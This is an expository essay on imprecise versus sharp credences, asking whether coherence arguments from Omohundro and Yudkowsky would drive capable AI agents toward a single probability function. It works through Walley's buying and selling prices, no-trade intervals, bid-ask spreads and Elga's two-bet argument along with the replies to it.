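# Would capable AI agents be driven toward sharp credences?

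## What sharp and imprecise credences are, and why capable agents might end up with sharp ones

A credence is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). In the Bayesian theory that dominates work on rational choice, an agent's credences are sharp, or precise, meaning that they all fit a single probability function. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values it places on the possible outcomes, each weighted by its credence in that outcome. A rival family of theories, with followers in statistics, economics and philosophy, allows an agent to have imprecise credences, which are represented by a set of probability functions instead of just one.

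Some writers on artificial intelligence expect capable AI agents to end up with a single probability function. They argue that an agent without one is open to avoidable losses, which a capable agent will not tolerate for long. Defenders of imprecise credences think that a set of probability functions is often the right response to limited evidence, however capable the agent.

### One event, many probabilities

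An agent with sharp credences assigns a single probability to rain tomorrow, say 0.45. An agent with imprecise credences may assign only a range, such as 0.3 to 0.6. Its credal set, C, then contains every probability function p for which p(rain) lies in that range. Theorists usually require a credal set to be closed, so that it includes its endpoints, and convex, so that any weighted average of two members is also a member.

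Let an act f pay f(s) if the world turns out to be in state s, with payoffs in units of utility so that attitudes to risk drop out. Each member of the set gives the act its own expected value. The smallest and largest of these values are the act's lower and upper expectations:

Eₚ(f) = Σ p(s) f(s), summed over all states s

L(f) = the minimum of Eₚ(f) over all p in C

U(f) = the maximum of Eₚ(f) over all p in C

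A ticket that pays 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise has a lower expectation of 3 and an upper expectation of 6. For a ticket that pays 10 if it doesn't rain, they are 4 and 7.

An agent with sharp credences can calculate one expected utility for each act and choose the act with the highest. An agent with a credal set has a lowest and a highest expected utility for each act, which don't settle which act is best, so it needs a further rule for choosing. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) compares several such rules, two of which matter most for what follows.

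- The maximin rule: choose the act f with the highest L(f).
- The permissive rule, or E-admissibility: an act f is allowed if, for at least one p in C, Eₚ(f) ≥ Eₚ(g) for every available act g.

The two rules can contradict each other. If the agent can choose between the two tickets and a sure payment of 4.5, the maximin rule selects the sure payment, because the tickets' lower expectations are only 3 and 4. The permissive rule forbids the sure payment, because the better of the two tickets is worth at least 5 whatever the probability of rain. It allows either ticket, since the rain ticket is best for members that assign rain a probability of 0.5 or more and the dry ticket is best for the rest. Troffaes finds the same conflict with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. Of six options, the maximin rule picks a constant payoff of 2.35, which is not the best option under any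 probability of heads.

So in a single choice, an agent that follows the permissive rule always picks an option that some agent with sharp credences would also pick, but an agent that follows the maximin rule may pick one that no agent with sharp credences would.

The two rules also give up different parts of Bayesian theory. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, explains that the maximin rule still ranks every pair of acts but violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that a preference between two acts should not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. A close relative of the permissive rule, on which an agent prefers one act to another only if it ranks higher under every member of the set, keeps that principle but gives up completeness, so some pairs of acts go unranked. Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them, and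 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives a behavioral test. A small bonus added to one option settles the choice if the agent values the two equally, but it need not if the agent cannot rank them. Under the permissive rule, the agent may take either the rain ticket or a sure 4.5, and if the sure amount rises to 4.6, it may still take either.

Learning works member by member. When the agent learns D, it updates each probability function in the ordinary way and drops any that gave D no chance:

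C after learning D = { p(· | D) : p in C, p(D) > 0 }, where p(X | D) = p(X and D) / p(D)

Suppose a barometer falls and, according to every member of the set, a fall is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. The member at 0.3 moves to about 0.46 and the member at 0.6 moves to 0.75, so the agent's credence in rain now runs from about 0.46 to 0.75.

### Why an agent might decline to pick a number

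The main motive for imprecise credences is that evidence can fail to single out a number. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Nothing in an onlooker's evidence favors a credence of 54% that the next object will be toothpaste over one of 18% or 91%. Plentiful evidence can also fail to single out a number when it conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses report that a coin is biased in opposite directions.

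A sharp credence also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses will have a credence near 0.5 that the next toss lands heads. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias may well also arrive at 0.5, by symmetry. An agent with imprecise credences can distinguish these cases by assigning heads only the value 0.5 for the tested coin and the full range from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

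Whether greater capability would sharpen an AI agent's credences depends largely on where the imprecision comes from. Elga presents the motive for imprecise credences in its strong form, on which the evidence itself doesn't support a precise credence, so no amount of extra computing power would help the onlooker. (He rejects imprecise credences anyway, using a pair of bets that together guarantee a profit.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield holds that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that real agents fall short of it only because their capacities are limited. If she is right, growing capability should by itself make an agent's credences sharper. But if the strong form of the motive is right, a much more capable agent with the same evidence would keep its credal set and would need better data to narrow it.

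Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that the complaint about arbitrary numbers applies to imprecise credences too. If the jellyfish case cannot justify 0.44 over 0.78, it is hard to see how it could justify the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over the interval from 0.2 to 0.80001. Carr proposes instead an agent with sharp credences who is uncertain which credences the evidence supports. Carr's objection is a good one against anyone who thinks the evidence demands one particular set of credences. But Carr defends only the claim that sharp credences are always permissible, which gives an agent that already has a credal set no reason to abandon it. Any pressure to do so has to come from what the agent does with its beliefs.

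Daniel Ellsberg made the link between evidence and choice in 1961. In the version that Hill presents, two urns hold only black and white balls. A person has counted the balls in one urn and knows that exactly half are black, but knows nothing more about the other urn. Many people would rather bet on a ball from the known urn, whether the winning color is black or white. No single probability function fits both preferences. The first requires black to be more probable from the known urn than from the unknown one, and the second requires the same of white. Both can't be true, because the probabilities of black and white must add up to 1 for each urn.

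A credal set can account for this pattern. If the probability of black from the unknown urn ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet on either color that pays 1 if it wins has a minimum expected value of 0.3 from the unknown urn and 0.5 from the known one. The maximin rule therefore favors the known urn both times. This preference for known odds is usually called ambiguity aversion. The permissive rule allows it but doesn't require it.

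### The argument about capable agents

The case for expecting sharpness in advanced AI has two premises and a conclusion.

1. If an agent lacks sharp beliefs and complete preferences, there is some series of choices in which it wastes resources.
2. Capable agents avoid wasting resources.
3. So capable agents come to act as expected-utility maximizers.

"Waste" covers two kinds of failure. In a sure loss, the agent accepts bets that leave it worse off whatever happens. In a dominated sequence, it makes a series of choices that does worse in every state than another available series. An agent can make a dominated sequence of choices without losing anything, by passing up a guaranteed gain.

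The first person to apply this reasoning to AI seems to have been Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist working on self-improving software, at the 2007 Singularity Summit. John von Neumann, Leonard Savage and others had derived expected-utility theory from axioms of rational choice, but Omohundro saw that a machine with a complicated history had no particular reason to satisfy those axioms. He thought it a stronger argument to show that violating them would leave the machine worse off. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, defines a vulnerability as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. His examples include an agent that drives in circles because it prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and an agent that accepts a bookmaker's bets and loses money wherever the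 roulette ball lands. He claims that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave like the rational agent of economics, with one utility function for its goals and one probability distribution for its beliefs.

The driving example does not count against imprecise credences. As Hill notes, an agent that follows the maximin rule ranks its options without cycles, so it never drives in circles around the bay. Any force the argument has against credal sets must come from bets and from series of choices under uncertainty.

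Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later developed this reasoning in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He takes a family of theorems to support the conclusion that if no consistent set of probabilities and utilities describes an agent's behavior, its strategy is strictly worse than some other strategy. For probabilities, he relies on Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. As he informally states it, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or is strictly worse than a rule that does. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that humans might be unable to spot a powerful machine's remaining lapses, in which case it would still look coherent to them.

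### Four routes for the pressure

Theorems of this kind describe what an agent risks. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong that assesses Omohundro's argument, points out that these theorems do not directly imply that anything will drive the agent to change. Some process has to drive the change, and there are four candidates.

The most familiar pressure toward sharp credences is exploitation by others. Another party notices the agent's pattern of choices and offers it deals that leave it worse off, until the agent adapts or runs out of money. This can happen only if the other party knows the pattern and has something suitable to trade.

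In deliberate self-modification, the agent itself examines how it makes decisions, foresees the losses and rewrites the faulty part before anybody exploits it. Omohundro relies mainly on this route. To explain why, he describes a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours every day for a month. Evolution would have removed the habit if shiny bumpers had been common in the bird's past, but it removes only faults that circumstances expose. He argues that a self-improving system would search in advance for situations that would expose its faults.

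Competitive selection can change the makeup of a population even if no agent ever revises a belief, because agents that waste less gain wealth, users or copies at the expense of the others. But selection cannot act on a weakness that never causes an agent any loss.

Finally, developers shape today's AI systems through training, in which an outside process adjusts the system's parameters to raise a score. What training favors depends on the score, so a score for winning bets may have quite different effects from a score for stating accurate probabilities.

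### Three things that "becoming sharp" could mean

In the strongest outcome, the agent's internal beliefs are sharp, meaning that one probability function guides everything it does, including how it learns. Omohundro (2007) predicts something close to this in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, writing that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture derived from von Neumann's economics. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) still expects systems to represent their goals as utility functions, but says only that they will try to act in ways that approximate rational economic behavior.

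As-if sharp behavior is a weaker condition. It requires only that, in a given problem, the agent act as some agent with sharp credences would, whatever its internal beliefs are like. Yudkowsky's Arbital essay illustrates the idea with a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. His spending will fit some consistent price per life, even if he has never thought of one. If he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 a life and nothing that costs more than $600,000, with no options in between, his choices fit any price in that range equally well, whether $510,000 or $590,000.

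An agent can also have imprecise beliefs and bet as if they were sharp. Elga describes a midpoint rule, on which an agent whose credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8 bets exactly as if it were 0.45. He objects that the rule defeats the purpose of imprecision, since evidence too vague to fix a credence should be too vague to fix a betting price. Also, an agent that follows the rule can bet the same as a sharp agent at first and differently after both receive the same evidence. If this agent sees the falling barometer from the rain example, its range becomes roughly 0.18 to 0.89, with a midpoint of 0.54. A sharp agent that started at 0.45 and read the barometer in the same way would now be at 0.62. A finding that an agent is as-if sharp therefore holds only for the problem in which it was tested.

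In the weakest outcome, only the agent's reports are sharp. A forecaster who must give a single number will give one, even if its underlying credence is imprecise. Scoring may add to this effect. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects to score best by reporting exactly what it believes. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. Anyone who trains a system with a strictly proper rule is therefore grading single numbers, and the system could score well without using those numbers to bet or plan.

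The routes do not all lead to the same outcome. Exploiters and competitors respond only to what an agent does, so at most they can directly force it to act as if its credences were sharp, and only in the situations that come up. Training on stated probabilities first changes what the agent states. Self-modification is the only route by which an agent could deliberately replace its credal set with a single probability function, but it might find it easier to keep the set and change its decision rule.

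## A trader who will neither buy nor sell

Exploitation by others is the easiest of the four pressures to test, because the test requires only an offer and the agent's response. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone names a price x, and the agent can buy a ticket at that price, sell one, or do nothing. The agent starts with no tickets, so selling one means receiving x now and owing $1 if the event occurs. The stakes are small enough that we can measure utility in dollars.

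At a price of x dollars, a sharp agent with a credence of 0.45 expects to gain 0.45 − x dollars by buying and x − 0.45 dollars by selling. It buys at any price below $0.45 and sells at any above. It is indifferent between trading and doing nothing only when the price is exactly $0.45.

Now suppose that the agent's credence runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and that it follows the maximin rule. Buying has its lowest expected value at a probability of 0.3 and selling has its lowest at 0.6, so the lower expectations are:

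Buying: 0.30 − x

Selling: x − 0.60

Doing nothing: 0

The agent buys below $0.30, sells above $0.60 and does nothing in between. A risk-neutral agent that refuses to buy at $0.40 must have a credence of 0.4 or less, and one that refuses to sell at $0.50 must have a credence of 0.5 or more. This agent refuses both trades, so across that range of prices it does not even behave as if it had a single sharp credence.

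Under the permissive rule, the agent may buy, sell, or do nothing at $0.45, because buying is best if the probability is 0.6, selling is best if it is 0.3, and doing nothing ties for best if it is 0.45. So a credal set produces two firm prices only when combined with a cautious decision rule.

### Walley's buying and selling prices

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who based probability on betting behavior, in effect assumed that anyone unwilling to buy a bet at a given price must be willing to sell it at that price, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. This assumption rules out a trader who will do neither. C.A.B. Smith questioned it in 1961, and the statistician Peter Walley built a full theory without it in 1991.

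In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda sets out Walley's interpretation. The lower expectation L(f) is the agent's highest buying price for a gamble f, meaning it will pay any amount below L(f). The upper expectation U(f) is its lowest selling price, meaning it will sell for any amount above U(f). The interpretation leaves open whether the agent trades at exactly those prices. If the two prices are equal, the agent has a single fair price for f.

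Walley's result is that an agent with such prices cannot be led into a sure loss, provided that a non-empty credal set C generates all of them. The proof is short. Suppose the agent buys some gambles, each for no more than its lower expectation, and sells others, each for no less than its upper expectation. Pick any p in C. Then:

For each gamble f that it buys: Eₚ(f) ≥ L(f) ≥ price paid

For each gamble g that it sells: Eₚ(g) ≤ U(g) ≤ price received

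Every deal therefore has an expected value of at least zero under p, and so does the whole package. A package that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value under any probability function, so this package cannot be a sure loss.

The set must be non-empty, which rules out some prices that look cautious. In a race with three runners, for example, an agent might pay up to $0.40 for a ticket on any runner and sell one for $0.50 or more. A bookmaker can sell the agent all three tickets for $1.20, and the agent will lose $0.20 because exactly one ticket will pay $1. Three exclusive outcomes can't each have a probability of at least 0.4, so no non-empty credal set generates these prices.

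An agent that applies the permissive rule to one offer at a time can also lose money, even with a non-empty credal set. It may buy the original ticket at $0.55, which is best if the probability is 0.6, and then sell it back at $0.35, which is best if the probability is 0.3. It has then lost $0.20 whatever happens. *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022) makes the general point that anyone whose buying price for a gamble is above their selling price is open to a sure loss. The permissive rule allows the agent to make both trades but doesn't require it to.

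Walley also requires prices to be coherent, which means an agent's other deals must not commit it to a better price than the one it quotes. Miranda's example is Jack, a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. The "green prize" pays 10,000 euros for a green ball, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. The "black prize" pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. Jack will pay up to 5,000 for the green prize but won't sell the black prize for less than 6,000. These prices don't expose him to a sure loss, but they are incoherent. Buying the green prize for 5,000 would change his wealth by 5,000, 0 or −5,000, depending on whether the ball is green, red or black. Selling the black prize for 5,000 would change it by 5,000, 0 or −4,000, which is never worse. If he accepts the purchase, he should accept the sale, so his minimum selling price is too high by his own standards.

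Prices are coherent exactly when some credal set generates them. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, different sets can generate the same prices, so even a complete list of an agent's prices need not identify its credal set.

### Why risk aversion does not explain the interval

*Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio* (Dow and Werlang, 1992) derived the no-trade interval for an investor who may also dislike risk. *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* (Chateauneuf and Ventura, 2009) restates the theorem. The investor has riskless wealth W and an increasing, concave utility function u, and can buy or sell any amount of an asset with uncertain payoff X at price q per unit.

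Suppose the investor buys t units. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so in every state:

u(W + t(X − q)) ≤ u(W) + u′(W) t (X − q)

Taking the lowest expected value of each side over the credal set gives:

lowest expected utility of buying ≤ u(W) + u′(W) t (L(X) − q)

If q is at or above L(X), the right-hand side is no more than u(W), the utility of staying out, so buying cannot help. If q is below L(X), a small enough purchase helps, because the two sides are almost equal when t is small. By the same reasoning, selling short, which means selling units the investor doesn't own, helps only when q is above U(X). The investor takes no position when q is between L(X) and U(X).

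Risk aversion affects how much the investor trades at prices outside the interval, but it doesn't move the endpoints. If the investor has sharp credences, L(X) and U(X) are equal, so the interval is a single price regardless of risk aversion.

Dow and Werlang represent beliefs by a capacity, a measure of likelihood on which an event and its opposite can add up to less than 1. If the capacity is convex, a theorem by David Schmeidler implies that valuing an asset with it is equivalent to taking the asset's lowest expected value over a credal set. Chateauneuf and Ventura borrow an example from Mukerji and Tallon, in which an asset pays 1 in a bad state and 3 in a good one. The investor gives the bad state a likelihood of 0.3 and the good state 0.4, so the probability of the good state can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. The investor buys below 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8 and sells above 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4.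 Dow and Werlang show in an earlier working paper, *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio* (1988), that the interval between the buying and selling prices widens as uncertainty aversion increases.

Chateauneuf and Ventura find that the no-trade interval still exists under a weaker condition, which is that the likelihoods of each event and its opposite add up to no more than 1. The agent at the three-runner race meets this condition because it assigns 0.4 to each runner winning and 0.5 to that runner losing. So a no-trade interval does not by itself show that an agent has a credal set or is safe from a sure loss.

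The economist Truman Bewley reached the same interval by assuming inertia, meaning that an agent leaves its current position only for an alternative with a higher expected value under every member of its credal set. The two accounts differ once the agent owns a ticket. An agent with inertia still won't sell for less than $0.60, but an agent that applies the maximin rule to its total wealth will sell for anything above the ticket's lower expectation of $0.30.

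### What doing nothing costs

Suppose the ticket costs $0.40 and the event's true chance is 0.5. A buyer gains ten cents on average, and the imprecise agent, which refuses the ticket, gains nothing. Refusing doesn't cause a sure loss, and it isn't a dominated choice, because the buyer ends up 40 cents worse off than the agent if the event doesn't occur. A single refusal is therefore not "waste" in either of the senses that the argument about capable agents relies on. Refusing several bets, however, can mean missing a guaranteed profit, as the next case shows.

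Forgone gains matter more when similar opportunities keep coming. Over 1,000 independent tickets like this one, a buyer would make $100 on average, and luck would rarely shift the total by more than about $30. An agent that stays out could fall far behind its competitors. But sharp credences are not enough to earn the $100. An agent with a sharp credence of 0.35 would sell all 1,000 tickets and, given the true chance, lose $100 on average. The imprecise agent could also learn from the outcomes, and it would start buying if its lowest probability rose above 0.4.

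They also matter when staying out costs money. If staying out costs c, the maximin agent buys below 0.30 + c and sells above 0.60 − c. At a cost of $0.05, its two prices are $0.35 and $0.55. At $0.15 they meet at $0.45. At that cost or any higher one, the agent is as-if sharp in this problem, because it trades just as a sharp agent with a credence of 0.45 would, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

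### A sharp dealer with two prices

*Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) likens a no-trade region of this kind to a bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which a dealer buys (the bid) and the price at which it sells (the ask). But dealers with sharp credences can quote a spread too. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) show that a risk-neutral dealer with no costs and no expected profit will still set its ask above its bid if some of its customers know more than it does.

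Suppose a dealer has a credence of 0.5 that the event will occur. Of its customers, 20% know the outcome and trade accordingly, and the other 80% buy or sell at random with equal probability. If a customer wants to buy, Bayes' rule gives:

P(buy | event) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

P(buy | no event) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

P(event | buy) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

If a customer wants to sell, the two likelihoods trade places:

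P(event | sell) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4

The dealer should therefore sell at $0.60 and buy at $0.40, the prices at which it breaks even on average given what each customer's request reveals. The customers most eager to trade tend to be the ones the dealer should most avoid, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Each trade also changes the next quotes. After selling a ticket, the dealer has a credence of 0.6, and the same calculation gives new prices of $0.50 and about $0.69. Glosten and Milgrom also consider a version of the model where bad prices put off uninformed customers. They find that if 30% of traders are informed, there may be no selling price at which the dealer breaks even, so an agent with sharp credences can also refuse to trade.

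This kind of suspicion may also explain some apparent ambiguity aversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that people prefer known odds in Ellsberg's problem because, in ordinary life, whoever offers a bet probably has an advantage. They show that an agent with sharp credences and this suspicion can make the same choices.

### What an AI agent's prices could reveal

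If an AI agent offers to buy the ticket at $0.40 and sell it at $0.60, an observer cannot conclude that its credence runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The sharp dealer quotes the same prices, and a sharp agent with a credence of 0.5 would too if it added a ten-cent margin on each side to cover its costs.

We can separate imprecision from adverse selection by varying the share of informed traders and telling the agent what that share is. The table compares the sharp dealer with a maximin agent whose credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and who updates each member of its credal set by Bayes' rule.

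| Share of informed traders | Sharp agent: buys at, sells at | Imprecise agent: buys at, sells at |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.40, $0.60 | $0.31, $0.69 |
| 10% | $0.45, $0.55 | $0.35, $0.65 |
| 0% | $0.50, $0.50 | $0.40, $0.60 |

The last case, where a coin toss decides whether the other party buys or sells, is the informative one. The request then carries no information, so only the imprecise agent still has a spread. For the test to work, the agent must believe the toss is random. It should also start with no tickets and pay no fees, and the stakes should be small, because a risk-averse agent with sharp credences may refuse a large fixed bet on either side.

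An observer who cannot control the agent's trading partners could study its past prices instead. Glosten and Milgrom prove that if adverse selection is the only source of the spread, successive price changes are uncorrelated. If the spread also covers costs or earns a profit, the changes are negatively correlated because prices bounce between the bid and the ask. An imprecise agent with fixed quotes would produce the same bounce, so the observer could find evidence against adverse selection alone but could not tell imprecision from an ordinary profit margin.

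An agent may still have imprecise credences even if the spread disappears in the coin-toss test. An agent that bets at the midpoint of its range would quote $0.50 for both buying and selling. The maximin agent in the table would do the same if refusing to trade cost it ten cents or more.

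## Two bets that together guarantee a profit

A trader loses nothing by refusing both to buy and to sell at the same price. But if it refuses to buy at one price and then refuses to sell at a higher one, it has turned down a risk-free profit. Elga bases his case for sharp credences on two such offers. Both are bets on a claim H, which can be anything the agent is unsure of, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

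- Bet A: the agent loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet B: the agent wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

The agent decides on bet A and faces bet B immediately afterward. It knows from the start that both offers are coming, its opinion about H doesn't change, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to it. Bet B amounts to buying a ticket for $10 that pays $25 if H is true, and bet A amounts to selling such a ticket for $15. An agent that accepts both bets makes $5 whether or not H is true, and an agent that rejects both makes nothing.

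Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this position will accept at least one of the bets, though not necessarily both. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in H expects to make $12.50 from bet B alone, and adding bet A would reduce that to $5. But accepting both bets is better than rejecting both whether or not H is true, and the agent can see this before the first offer.

### Why a sharp agent never rejects both

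For an agent with a sharp credence x in H, the expected values are:

Bet A: −10x + 15(1 − x) = 15 − 25x

Bet B: 15x − 10(1 − x) = 25x − 10

The agent accepts bet A if x is below 0.6 and bet B if x is above 0.4, and every value of x meets at least one of these conditions. The two expected values always add up to $5, so they can't both be zero or less. Bet B adds the same amount to the agent's expected wealth whether or not it has accepted bet A, so the agent can judge each offer separately and still never reject both.

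Now take an agent whose credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8 and who applies the maximin rule to each bet separately:

L(bet A) = −10 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.2 = −5

L(bet B) = 15 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.9 = −7.50

L(both bets) = 5

Rejecting a bet is worth 0, more than either bet's lower expectation, so the agent rejects both and misses the sure $5. Bet A's lower expectation comes from the member of the credal set at 0.8, and bet B's from the member at 0.1. No member gives both bets a negative expected value. Because the agent judges the bets separately, it evaluates each at a different worst-case probability, though the two probabilities cannot both be right.

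Elga notes that a similar pair of bets exists for any agent with an imprecise credence. If the credence runs from a to b, the agent will refuse to buy a $1 ticket for just over a and refuse to sell one for just under b, so it can miss a sure profit of almost b − a. That is close to 70 cents for the agent above, but less than two cents for one whose credence runs from 0.49 to 0.51.

### Elga's search for a decision rule

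Elga argues by elimination. He thinks that anyone who allows rational agents to have imprecise credences must explain how those credences guide choice. The explanation must rule out rejecting both bets, but it must also let an agent with a wide range take or leave bet B when nobody has offered it bet A. He finds no plausible rule that meets both demands.

The permissive rule fails the first demand. Accepting bet A is best if the probability of H is 0.1 and rejecting it is best if the probability is 0.8, so the agent may do either. The agent may also accept or reject bet B, so the rule allows it to reject both. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who defended a version of this rule, accepted this consequence because he didn't think an agent had to use the same probability function in two separate decisions. Elga finds it absurd, but admits that he has no argument beyond asking readers to imagine such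 an agent and agree that it has gone wrong.

The midpoint rule fails the second demand. With a midpoint of 0.45, the agent expects $3.75 from bet A and $1.25 from bet B, so it takes both. But the rule also fixes an exact price for every other bet on H. Lennertz (2022) extends the point to any rule that makes a person always act on one particular member of the credal set. It is then unclear how that member differs from a precise credence.

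Elga considers three more proposals, each of which links the second choice to the first.

Under the narrowing proposal, acting changes the agent's beliefs. When the agent rejects bet A, its range shrinks from 0.1–0.8 to 0.6–0.8, and it then accepts bet B. Elga objects that the agent's opinion changes without new evidence. Someone with vague beliefs about the weather might reasonably put on either a rain poncho or a suede jacket. Under this proposal, choosing the poncho would make them confident of rain, and choosing the jacket, confident of a dry day.

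On the planning proposal, an agent that rejects bet A keeps its beliefs but also forms a plan to accept bet B. On the sequence proposal, each rejection is permissible, but the sequence of rejecting both bets is not. Elga adapts the sequence proposal partly from a principle that Brian Weatherson defends in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*.

Elga answers both with the same example. Sally cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence about rain. In one situation, she has just rejected bet A and now faces bet B. In another, bet B is the only offer she ever gets. Her beliefs are the same in both situations, and so are the financial results of accepting or rejecting bet B. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept bet B in the first situation and leave her free to reject it in the second. If breaking a plan doesn't bother Sally, he argues, a rule against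 breaking plans is no better founded than a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of plan-based choice reject this argument.

### What Elga corrected

Elga had counted the maximin rule among those that permit rejecting both bets, but Elga (2012), *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, withdraws that claim and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with the correction. The claim mistakenly assumed that the agent judges each bet alone, even though it knows both are coming. An agent that looks ahead first works out what it would do about bet B in each case. The table gives the lower expectation of the agent's total winnings, as calculated in Mahtani (2016), *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*.

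| Choice on bet A | Then accepts bet B | Then rejects bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $5 | −$5 |
| Reject | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent will make the same choice on bet B as on bet A. Its first choice is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets and makes the profit.

Elga grants that the maximin rule escapes his argument, but he points to a drawback that Seidenfeld had identified. An agent following the rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose our agent can bet on a fair coin that has no connection with H, winning $3 on heads and losing $2 on tails. The bet has an expected value of $0.50 under every member of the agent's credal set. Before the agent decides, someone who has seen the coin and knows whether H is true offers to say whether the two "match", meaning that the coin landed heads and H is true, or tails and H is false.

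If the agent hears that they match, it learns that the coin shows heads exactly if H is true. Its credence in heads then runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and the bet's lower expectation falls to −$1.50. If it hears that they don't match, its credence in heads runs from 0.2 to 0.9, and the lower expectation is −$1. It would refuse the bet either way, so an agent that foresees this will pay up to $0.50 not to be told.

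Suppose the agent pays ten cents not to hear the news and then takes the bet. However the coin landed, it would have been ten cents better off hearing the news for free and taking the bet anyway. So a maximin agent that looks ahead collects Elga's $5 but can still make a dominated sequence of choices in cases like this one. To avoid this sequence, it would have to stick with the bet even after hearing news that makes the bet look bad by its own rule.

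Elga also withdraws his claim that the midpoint rule makes an agent bet as if it had sharp credences. He credits the counterexample to Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas*, and concludes that the rule is in worse shape than he had thought. A race with three runners shows how bad it can be. If all the agent believes is that each runner has at least a 0.1 chance of winning, each runner's chance runs from 0.1 to 0.8, with a midpoint of 0.45. An agent that applies the rule to each ticket separately will pay $0.44 for a $1 ticket on every runner. It spends $1.32, gets back $1 and loses $0.32 whoever wins. (Using one fixed weighted average of the members would avoid this, because the three averages would add up to 1.)

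### How much the agent must know about itself

Backward induction means settling the last choice first and then working back to the earlier ones. It solves the problem for the maximin agent, but not necessarily for every imprecise agent. The argument for extending it to all of them is that accepting both bets beats rejecting both in every state, so an agent that foresees both bets should accept the first, whatever it thinks about H.

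But to use backward induction, the agent must predict its last choice, and the permissive rule doesn't determine that choice. Mahtani shows that the rule still allows the agent to accept or reject bet B even if it takes its first choice into account. If the agent expects to accept bet B regardless, its first choice is between a sure $5 and bet B alone. If it expects to reject bet B regardless, its first choice is between bet A alone and nothing. Neither case has an option that is better in every state. Accepting bet A is clearly better only if the agent expects to accept bet B after accepting bet A and to reject bet B after rejecting bet A.

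The maximin rule produces this pattern. An agent that has accepted bet A will lose $10 if H is true, so it has a reason to accept bet B, which covers that loss, that an agent without bet A lacks. The example of Sally doesn't count against the rule, because if she follows maximin, she rejects bet B whether she rejected bet A or was never offered it.

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler sets out what the agent must know for this to work. Elga's principle assumes only that the agent knows about both offers and that its beliefs about H don't change. Chandler's weaker principle also requires that, at the first choice, the agent knows its own credal set and is certain that its beliefs about H will stay the same, that it will choose rationally at the second offer, and that it will remember its first choice.

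He then proves that a maximin agent that meets these conditions accepts at least one bet, whatever its range of probabilities for H. Let a be the lowest probability in that range.

1. If a is above 0.4, bet B has a lower expectation of 25a − 10, which is more than 0. An agent that has rejected bet A will therefore accept bet B.
2. If a is 0.4 or less, rejecting bet A has a lower expectation of at most 0, because at probability a neither accepting nor rejecting bet B is then worth more than that. Accepting bet A has a lower expectation of at least $5, because the agent can add bet B and secure that amount. It therefore accepts bet A.

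The permissive rule violates even the weaker principle. Chandler's example is a credal set with two members, one that gives H probability 1 and one that gives it probability 0. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to accept or reject bet B, whatever it does about bet A. Under the first member, accepting bet A is worth −$2.50 and rejecting it is worth $7.50, so the agent may reject it. Under the second, bet B is worth −$10, so the agent may reject that too.

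Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. Chandler adds that ordinary dominance reasoning can't establish Elga's principle, because the agent never faces a single choice between taking both bets and taking neither. It decides on bet A first and on bet B later.

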